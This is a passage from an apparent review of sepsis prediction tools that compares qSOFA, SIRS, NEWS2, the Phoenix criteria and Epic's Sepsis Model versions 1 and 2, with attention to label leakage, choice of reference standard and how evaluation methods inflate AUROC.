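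Perman, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2020), in *The sensitivity of qSOFA calculated at triage and during emergency department treatment*, studied 2,859 such patients at a large urban teaching hospital in the United States. Of those with a positive qSOFA on arrival, 26% died, compared with 12% of the others. The AUROC for death was 0.59 for qSOFA on arrival and 0.50 for SIRS. This comparison puts SIRS at a disadvantage, because the researchers identified patients partly by the SIRS criteria, and nearly all of them met those criteria at some point in their emergency stay. But *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3* reports much the same pattern in 631 intensive care patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, with an AUROC for death of 0.70 for SOFA and 0.53 for SIRS.

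SOFA and qSOFA measure severity among patients who already have sepsis, but SIRS hardly does. Some of their advantage over SIRS in the Pennsylvania data must come from measuring severity rather than from detecting sepsis better. The published figures don't show how much.

Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. Severity therefore belongs in the definition, but so does the cause, and a score can predict death very well without any information about the cause. In the intensive care patients studied in *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, SOFA predicted death significantly better among patients without an infection than among those with one. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that none of the organ dysfunction scores they tested can show whether something other than infection caused the dysfunction. They note that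 a patient with dementia may have one qSOFA point at all times.

### How many patients qSOFA misses, and when

The Pennsylvania results also allow a rough check of qSOFA against the task force's own criterion for sepsis, at least 2 SOFA points. The published percentages imply that, of the 66,522 patients outside intensive care, about 22,600 met that criterion and about 15,500 had a positive qSOFA. Seymour and colleagues report that 75% of patients with a positive qSOFA also had at least 2 SOFA points. If that percentage also applies outside intensive care, qSOFA identified about 11,700 of the 22,600, or roughly half, even though it predicted death better than SOFA. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the overlap was greater in intensive care.

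qSOFA may also flag patients late. In the study by Perman and colleagues, only 17.9% of the patients with sepsis had a positive score when they arrived. This rose to 48% when the researchers used the worst readings from the emergency stay, which lasted eight hours on average. Patients with a negative score on arrival accounted for 273 of the 407 deaths among those with a recorded score. Their death rate was 11.7%, higher than the roughly 10% that Singer and colleagues give for patients with at least 2 SOFA points.

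Patients with a positive qSOFA on arrival received antibiotics after 125 minutes on average, and the others after 197 minutes. The data come from 2003 to 2009, before qSOFA existed, so the score can't have caused the difference. Staff had presumably noticed that the patients they treated sooner were very ill. An alert would have been more useful for the patients who waited longer, but qSOFA would not have flagged them.

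Seymour and colleagues also limited the readings in records from northern California to the three hours before and after doctors first suspected infection, and the AUROC for death did not change significantly. This suggests that qSOFA can rank patients by risk fairly early, but good ranking doesn't guarantee that many of them will have reached two points when they arrive at the hospital.

### Better for death, or better for sepsis?

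Two meta-analyses compare qSOFA and SIRS as predictors of death. *Performance of the quick Sequential (sepsis-related) Organ Failure Assessment score* pools 23 studies of 146,551 patients outside intensive care, and *Prognostic Accuracy of qSOFA and SIRS for Mortality in the Emergency Department* pools prospective studies of emergency patients.

| Pooled results for death | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
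|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA, outside intensive care | 51% | 83% | 0.74 |
| SIRS, outside intensive care | 86% | 29% | 0.71 |
| qSOFA, emergency departments | 43% | 89% | 0.76 |
| SIRS, emergency departments | 80% | 39% | 0.67 |

qSOFA has a higher AUROC than SIRS in both groups of studies, but in the larger group the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.816). At the usual threshold, qSOFA misses about half of the patients who die. SIRS misses far fewer but also flags most of the survivors.

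A third meta-analysis, by Fernando and colleagues, covered 38 studies and also looked at diagnosis. It found that qSOFA was better at predicting death and SIRS was better for diagnosing sepsis, according to the summary by Kovach, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) in *Comparative prognostic accuracy of sepsis scores for hospital mortality in adults*. Kovach and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because only 10 of the 38 studies used a standard definition of suspected infection.

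"Better for diagnosis" here may mean little more than "more sensitive". *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients* reports that SIRS caught 86% of sepsis cases in patients with blood cancers and qSOFA caught 42%. But SIRS also flagged 76% of patients without sepsis, compared with 9% for qSOFA, and had a lower AUROC for sepsis (0.57 against 0.67). Kiya (2025), in *Predictive performance of clinical scores and survival outcomes in critically ill patients*, tested both scores against doctors' diagnoses in 285 intensive care patients in Ethiopia. On the first day, SIRS had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 34%, while qSOFA had 58% and 59%. When used as yes/no tests, both had an AUROC of 0.59.

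Neither SIRS nor qSOFA seems to recognise infection well. Perman and colleagues cite a study of 1,045 emergency patients with suspected infection, in which the AUROC for confirmed infection was 0.65 for SIRS and 0.58 for qSOFA. The main argument for SIRS over qSOFA is therefore that it catches more patients, though it also raises many more false alarms.

### A prompt or a screen?

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes the main international treatment guidelines, accepted the new definition of sepsis in its 2017 edition but did not adopt qSOFA as a screen, according to *Sepsis Definitions*. In 2021 it recommended against choosing qSOFA over SIRS, NEWS or MEWS (an older early warning score) as a single screening tool.

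The latest edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA as a single screening tool for acutely ill patients in hospital, with moderate certainty in the evidence. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* attributes this to qSOFA's lower sensitivity. The edition appeared online on 23 March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines Released for Management of Sepsis in Adults, Children* (2026). The two societies behind the guidelines also convened the Sepsis-3 task force.

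The defence of qSOFA is that it was never proposed as a screen for all patients, so hospitals that used it that way misused it. Seymour and colleagues tested it only in people whose doctors already suspected an infection, and write that it can't by itself separate infected patients from others. They expected this to matter little in practice, because doctors in many American and European hospitals suspect infection promptly. Singer and colleagues add that a low score should never delay the investigation or treatment of an infection. Machado, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Accuracy of the Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment in Brazil*, similarly distinguish qSOFA's original purpose as a prompt from its frequent use for screening, which requires high sensitivity.

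Singer and colleagues suggest that a positive qSOFA result should lead doctors to look for organ dysfunction, step up treatment, monitor the patient more often or consider intensive care. Predicting death is a sensible way to choose a score for this use, because a patient who is likely to die needs all of these, and the doctor has already considered whether the patient has an infection.

But the task force went beyond that use. Singer and colleagues introduce qSOFA under the heading "Screening for Patients Likely to Have Sepsis". They also suggest that a positive score should make doctors consider infection in patients not already thought to be infected. Seymour and colleagues studied no such patients, and they caution that their data alone do not require doctors to look for infection whenever a patient has qSOFA points. Hospitals that used qSOFA as a general screen went beyond the evidence,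 but the task force had given them some encouragement.

### NEWS2, a general warning score used for sepsis

The Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012, adapting it from an earlier score that researchers had tuned to predict death within 24 hours. *Accuracy of automated computer-aided risk scoring systems* lists the seven items that nurses record: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of alertness. Each item scores at most 3 points, and the maximum total is 20. The College's 2017 revision, NEWS2, added new confusion to the alertness item, and a separate oxygen scale for patients whose readings are normally low because of lung disease.

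As with other early warning scores, a patient can have a high NEWS2 total without any sign of infection. The Royal College therefore asks staff to consider infection separately. According to its 2017 report, which *Association between hospital frailty risk score, risk of sepsis and adverse outcomes* quotes, a total of 5 or more most likely represents sepsis in a patient who has an infection, shows signs of one or is at high risk of one.

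NICE took a similar approach when it revised its sepsis guidance in January 2024. It relies on hospital staff to suspect sepsis first, and recommends that they then use NEWS2 to judge severity and urgency in people aged 16 or over. A total of 7 or more means a high risk of severe illness or death from sepsis, and 5 or 6 means a moderate risk. NICE recommends that patients at high risk generally get antibiotics within an hour, and those at moderate risk within three hours if staff still think a bacterial infection is likely.

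A study of emergency medical admissions in York and Northern Lincolnshire shows why that first step is needed. In *Computer aided national early warning score to predict risk of sepsis*, Mohammed and colleagues tested NEWS on about 71,000 admissions, whether or not anyone suspected infection. Diagnosis codes showed sepsis in 4.5% of patients in York and 8.5% in Northern Lincolnshire. A NEWS of 5 or more identified 47% of the sepsis cases in York and 38% in Northern Lincolnshire. These figures are for NEWS alone (model M0). The researchers also built two computer-aided versions, and the fuller one (M2) identified 53% of the York cases.

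Most of the improvement in AUROC came from adding age and sex, which are not signs of infection. NEWS alone had an AUROC for sepsis of 0.71 at both sites. Age and sex raised it to 0.76 in York and 0.78 in Northern Lincolnshire. Adding the separate vital signs as well raised it by only about another 0.01. With the threshold lowered to 4, the fuller model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 76%, according to Healio's *Computer-assisted model accurately predicts sepsis* (2019). At the rates of sepsis in these hospitals, that gives a PPV of 11% to 19%.

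NEWS detects sepsis much better when researchers start with patients who have a suspected or proven infection. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score* covers 556 emergency patients with suspected infection. A NEWS of 5 or more identified 86% of sepsis cases, compared with 34% for a positive qSOFA. *The Ability of NEWS2 to Detect Sepsis in Adult Patients* reports almost the same sensitivity for NEWS2 in 555 patients with bacteria in their blood.

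The reference standard explains part of this difference. Both of these studies used SOFA to decide who had sepsis. Low blood pressure, poor oxygen levels or reduced consciousness can add points to SOFA and NEWS alike, so some agreement between them is inevitable. The York study used diagnosis codes, which don't overlap with NEWS in this way but have the weaknesses that affected the Melbourne study.

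Kovach and colleagues tested NEWS as a predictor of death in 10,942 patients with suspected infection at a Seattle hospital. They chose not to test how well it detected sepsis, because they had no gold standard. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS*, pooled 26 studies of patients with suspected sepsis. *National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) as a prognostic tool* includes 159 emergency patients who met the criteria for sepsis. The table shows these results for predicting death beside those for sepsis. The specificity in the third row comes from the published counts.

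| Patients | Outcome | Sensitivity at 5 or more | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency medical admissions, York and Northern Lincolnshire | Sepsis (codes) | 38–47% | – | 0.71 |
| Emergency patients with suspected infection | Sepsis (Sepsis-3) | 86% | 55% | – |
| Patients with bacteria in the blood | Sepsis (SOFA) | 87% | 52% | 0.77 |
| Hospital patients with suspected infection, Seattle | Death | 99% | 12% | 0.85 |
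| Patients with suspected sepsis, 26 studies | Death | 73% | 52% | – |
| Emergency patients with sepsis | Death | – | – | 0.66 |

The AUROC of NEWS for death ranges from 0.66 to 0.85, and its AUROC for sepsis falls within that range, so these figures don't show that NEWS is always better at predicting death than at finding sepsis. The choice of patients seems to matter at least as much as the choice of outcome. The Seattle figure of 0.85 also includes the patients' age, sex and race, though Kovach and colleagues obtained similar results without them. Despite their high AUROC, a total of 5 was not a useful cutoff, because 88% of the survivors reached it at some point in a 48-hour window.

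The evidence suggests that NEWS2 detects sepsis poorly when nobody has first asked whether the patient might have an infection. With this in mind, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Prehospital early warning scores for adults with suspected sepsis*, assessed 21 early warning scores for ambulance patients in Sheffield alongside the paramedics' impressions of what was wrong.

Researchers are still adjusting NEWS to predict death in patients with suspected infection. In *Adding age and sex to improve adverse outcome prediction in suspected infection*, Turgman, Boelens and colleagues (2026) added age and sex, as the first York model did, but tested how well the adjusted score predicted death within 30 days or admission to intensive care. Age could well improve prediction of both sepsis and death, because older people are more likely to get sepsis and more likely to die of other causes.

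### The Phoenix criteria for children

In January 2024, an international task force convened by the Society of Critical Care Medicine replaced the pediatric version of the old SIRS-based definition of sepsis with the Phoenix criteria. Using a method similar to that of Sepsis-3, researchers searched hospital records from several countries for the measures of organ dysfunction that best predicted death among children with suspected infection. The score covers breathing, circulation, blood clotting and the nervous system. A child with a suspected infection and at least 2 points meets the criteria for sepsis.

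The group that developed the Phoenix criteria was more explicit than the Sepsis-3 group about the limits of this approach. It said the score was not designed to screen children or to identify sepsis early. By the time a child has 2 points, one or more organs are already failing, so a hospital that waited for that score would start treatment late.

Later researchers have instead used the Phoenix criteria to define the outcome that other models predict. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) describes models that use information from a child's first four hours in an emergency department to estimate the chance of sepsis in the next 48 hours. The researchers excluded children who already had sepsis in those four hours, so the models have to predict cases that the Phoenix score would not yet have identified. They defined sepsis as suspected infection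 with a Phoenix score of at least 2, or death within 48 hours of arrival.

In a test on 719,298 visits, the models had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94. At the thresholds the researchers chose, a positive result from the better model multiplied the odds of sepsis by 4.7 to 6.2. Such a result would raise a child's chance of sepsis from 1 in 200 to at most about 3%.

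## The Epic Sepsis Model: learning from billing codes and clinicians' actions

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, trained its first sepsis model on cases that doctors had already recognised. Like the developers of qSOFA, who used deaths as a stand-in for sepsis, Epic had no test for the condition, so it used hospital bills and the time at which staff began to act. A model trained on such labels may learn to detect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, which would make its alert unnecessary.

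Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025 version 2 was making live predictions for 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals. More than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### How version 1 works

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

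log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the estimated risk of sepsis, each *x* is an input such as a blood result, and each *b* after the first is the weight of an input. Training finds the weights that best fit data from past patients, with a penalty for large weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. An input that correlates strongly with the label tends to keep a large weight, even if a doctor would learn nothing new from it.

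The inputs include demographic details, laboratory results and medications. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the medications include antibiotics. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Karandeep Singh, who later helped to test the model, described how Epic labeled that data in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory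 tests. Singh objected that billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. He also said that the model in effect learned to predict only sepsis that clinicians had noticed, and only at the moment they noticed it.

Accounts of the labels differ somewhat. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) says that Epic used lactate values to classify patients. On either account, the label depends on what clinicians did, because a lactate value exists only if someone orders the test. The hospital would not have billed for sepsis that nobody recognised, so the patients for whom an alert would be most useful would have entered the training data as negative cases.

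### How a doctor's suspicion leaks into the score

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that comes from the label, or from people who already know the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the record, the score jumps at its next update, and an alert fires at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient's results meet a study's definition of sepsis. The study counts the alert as correct and 45 minutes early, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

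Kamran and colleagues studied 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan's academic medical center. In 85% of them, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Among the patients who received antibiotics, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

Leakage can make a useless alert look accurate. In the same data, doctors ordered blood cultures for 72% of the patients with sepsis. If they also ordered cultures for 10% of other patients, an alert that fired whenever a doctor ordered one would have an AUROC of (0.72 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.81. That is within the 0.76 to 0.83 range that Epic reported for version 1, but the alert would only tell doctors what they had just done. If researchers counted only alerts that fired before the order, there would be none, and the AUROC would be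 0.5.

### Two tests at the University of Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining two standards: the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a diagnosis code accompanied by two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours.

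The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis (a PPV of 12%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

Staff were already treating most of the 843 cases the model caught, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. A hospital would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. Alerts probably did not prompt the timely treatment of the other 660 because, according to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study excluded hospitalisations that were eligible for alerts.

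Kamran and colleagues then tested how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after staff had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same center between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score within a set period, and shortened that period in two steps.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
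| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so picking patients at random would have done about as well. The AUROC fell most, from 0.62 to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order. Removing only those that followed an order for fluids lowered it to 0.61.

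Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 probably comes from the method rather than from leakage. As in Melbourne, longer stays gave patients more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others, which favoured the model in the first row. But the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after only five hours, so in the second row the researchers compared about five hours of scores for patients with sepsis against whole stays for the others. This counts against the model and may be why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

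A second model allows a rough estimate of the leakage. Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no information on what doctors had ordered. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 over the same step. The difference in the number of scores affects both models, so the extra fall of 0.06 is a better guide to how much Epic's model gained from clinicians' orders. This is much smaller than the 0.40 difference between the first and last rows of the table. Neither model could find sepsis before staff did.

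### Results from other hospitals

Ostermayer and colleagues found the same problem with timing at two county emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 was sending live alerts. They studied all 145,885 adult visits in 2023 and used Sepsis-3 to decide who had sepsis. The alert fired in 7,183 visits, and in 2,253 of these the patient had sepsis at some point during their stay. It missed another 3,180 visits with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 41% and its PPV was 31%.

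These figures do not account for when the alert fired. The median warning was 0 minutes, because half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun. Only 550 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis (10%) developed it within six hours after an alert. The published sensitivity for that window is higher, at 14.7%, because the calculation leaves out the 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis began outside it.

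*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval is below Epic's reported range. Two of the three are the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping dates at the same center, so many patients were probably counted twice.

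The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the third study, which used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The AUROCs that Patel and colleagues list for each hospital range from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis (12% of patients) had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the least (4% and 4.8%) both had 0.72. The prevalence of sepsis doesn't directly affect the AUROC, so a more likely explanation is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis also have many other very ill patients, who are harder to tell apart from those with sepsis.

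Patel and colleagues also reviewed Epic's other prediction tools:

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Poor labels can't explain all of these gaps. Hospitals can record a missed appointment with little ambiguity, yet the tool that predicts missed appointments fell short by 0.15, about as much as the sepsis model. Models commonly perform somewhat worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data.

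### Epic's replies

After the 2021 study, Epic told MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had not taken into account the analysis and "required fine tuning" that must come before a hospital uses the model. It made the same point to Tech Brew (2021) and added that other research had produced different results.

The first reply is weak if tuning means choosing another threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as a model with static coefficients, so hospitals can't adjust its weights. A new threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63, and a lower one would have caught more sepsis only by flagging more than 18% of patients.

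The second reply is stronger. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues, who defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Version 1 may well have predicted its own label about as accurately as Epic claimed. If so, the main fault was in what Guerdan and colleagues call measurement, the step where Epic chose what would stand in for sepsis.

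Epic changed the label in version 2. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company says that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". This is a fair defence of the original design, although Epic released version 1 two years after Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016.

### What changed in version 2

Version 2 is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree learns to correct the errors that remain:

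*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *η* *h*ₘ(*x*)

*F*ₘ is the prediction after *m* trees, *h*ₘ is the newest tree, and *η* is a small number that limits how much any one tree can change the prediction. Unlike a simple weighted sum, such a model can weight the same reading differently in different patients. For example, a fast pulse might count for more if the patient also has a fever.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and kept 66 features. According to Dutta and colleagues, the features still include the medications staff give.

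The label is now Sepsis-3, and a hospital can train the model on its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Epic fixed the type of model and its inputs, and the local data determined how the model combined those inputs.

The new label depends less on billing habits, but it still depends on a clinician suspecting an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the label leaves out any patient with sepsis who never received a culture and antibiotics. Version 2 can't learn from those patients as sepsis cases, and the validations can't show whether it would find them.

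### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. For each system, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay without sepsis, days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
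| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The excluded cases are patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count, because those scores vary too much. This is a reasonable precaution, but a hospital should not expect the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases at these thresholds.

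Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, so the two versions can be compared fairly directly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. The improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 2021 study would suggest, because version 1 scored above that study's AUROC of 0.63 on these patients. Epic replaced the label and the type of model and introduced local training all at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

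False alarms remain common. Even at Oregon, which had the highest PPV, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold, sepsis followed within 12 hours for one in every 21 to 35. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

### Does version 2 warn doctors before they know?

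To test this, Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cutoff back to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the model correctly flagged a patient, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Leakage through treatment therefore seems to be a much smaller problem than in version 1.

As in Melbourne, staff could see the alerts, so some alerts may count as correct only because they prompted the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small. The hospitals had already been acting on version 1 alerts before the switch.

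Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. Dutta and colleagues report that, for Sepsis-3, accuracy did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already set time zero for Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotic, so the new cutoff would have removed few scores, if any.

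The result was different when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although they write in their discussion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The fall may come from a change in which patients the analysis included, rather than from leakage. It may have kept mainly patients for whom doctors ordered a lactate test, who are sicker than average and more likely to have sepsis. That could explain why the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across sensitivities and tends to rise when the condition is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38, when a simple loss of information would be expected to lower it.

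### Three ways to count sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores, for the same 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, against three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to hospital records. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. SEP-1, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the basis of hospital quality reporting in the United States. The CDC designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), to track how common sepsis is. It requires organ dysfunction together with sustained antibiotic treatment.

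| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zero | First culture or antibiotic | Two SIRS criteria with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Median time zero after arrival | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Version 2 was trained on Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Timing may be part of the reason, because a later time zero gives a patient's readings more time to become abnormal. The AUROCs rise in the same order as the median times. SEP-1 also requires several abnormal readings, so its cases may be easier to detect.

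At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 11% for Sepsis-3, 7% for SEP-1 and 6% for ASE, so a higher AUROC didn't mean fewer false alarms. SEP-1 identifies fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, which lowers the PPV.

Two hospitals could therefore buy the same model and report AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94 even if their patients were the same. The same problem affects comparisons over time. The 2021 Michigan study used a composite definition, so a better model explains only part of the gap between its AUROC of 0.63 for version 1 and the 0.89 for version 2 at Mass General Brigham.

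### Easy negatives

The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the choice of definition. When the analysis was limited to the 43,247 patients whom Mass General Brigham admitted from its emergency departments, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, from 0.94 to 0.84 for SEP-1, and from 0.85 to 0.69 for ASE.

This is probably because most patients in the study went home. People come to emergency departments with sprained ankles and minor cuts, and their readings are mostly normal. A model can easily rank these patients, called easy negatives, below a patient with sepsis, and each correct ranking improves its measured performance.

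The AUROC is an average over all pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so the published counts show how much they matter. Patients admitted from the emergency department made up 74% of the sepsis cases but only 20% of the patients without sepsis. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of pairs in which both patients came from this group:

0.74 × 0.20 = 0.15

The model had an AUROC of 0.75 on that 15% of pairs. To reach 0.89 overall, it must have averaged about 0.91 on the other 85%. Emergency patients who went home made up 70% of all patients without sepsis. By the same calculation, 52% of all pairs compare one of these discharged patients with a sepsis patient admitted from the emergency department.

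These easy comparisons have some relevance, because a model that runs in an emergency department has to score everyone who comes in, and an alert that often fired for sprained ankles would be intolerable. But doctors rarely need help telling a sprained ankle from sepsis. They are more likely to need it with a patient who is clearly ill and might have sepsis, heart failure or a clot in the lung, and 0.75 is the more relevant figure for that decision. At the best-balanced threshold for patients admitted from the emergency department, the model caught 69% of the sepsis cases but flagged 36% of all patients in that group.

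Other results from Mass General Brigham follow the same pattern. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses graded as less urgent, but 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well individual scores predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They explain that intensive care patients all have a high risk already, so the model has less to distinguish them by.

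The mix of patients may also explain some of the differences between the four health systems. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs, and half of their patients without sepsis stayed for about five hours or less. Wong, Currey and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model is probably better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient comes to hospital.

### One result per patient or one per score

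Most studies of the model reduce each hospital stay to its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues, in a preprint on three hospitals near Boston, argue that this makes the model look better than it does to doctors who receive its alerts. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations in 2024, 3.3% of them with sepsis, and used a version of the model that had not been trained locally.

The AUROC was 0.86 with one result per patient. For patients with sepsis, this method used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

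At every hour of the stay, Tuttle and colleagues then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. This method also removes many of the easy negatives, because the later comparisons include only patients still in hospital after those with minor problems have gone home.

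Other studies of individual scores found better results. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Both pooled scores from different points in the stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour before averaging. Both also used locally trained models, which may have helped. But local training doesn't seem to matter much when studies count one result per patient, since 0.86 is within the range for the four health systems that did train the model.

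Hospitals often silence an alert for some hours after it fires, to spare staff from repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm early in the stay could suppress a correct alert when the patient was about to develop sepsis.

### Whether version 2 detects sepsis or severity

None of the three 2026 validations tested version 2 against death. The lower AUROCs among the sickest patients suggest that some of version 2's accuracy comes from separating ill people from well ones, but sepsis may instead be harder to recognise in people with other serious problems. A model that measured only severity could also reach an AUROC of 0.75 among admitted patients if those with sepsis were sicker than the rest.

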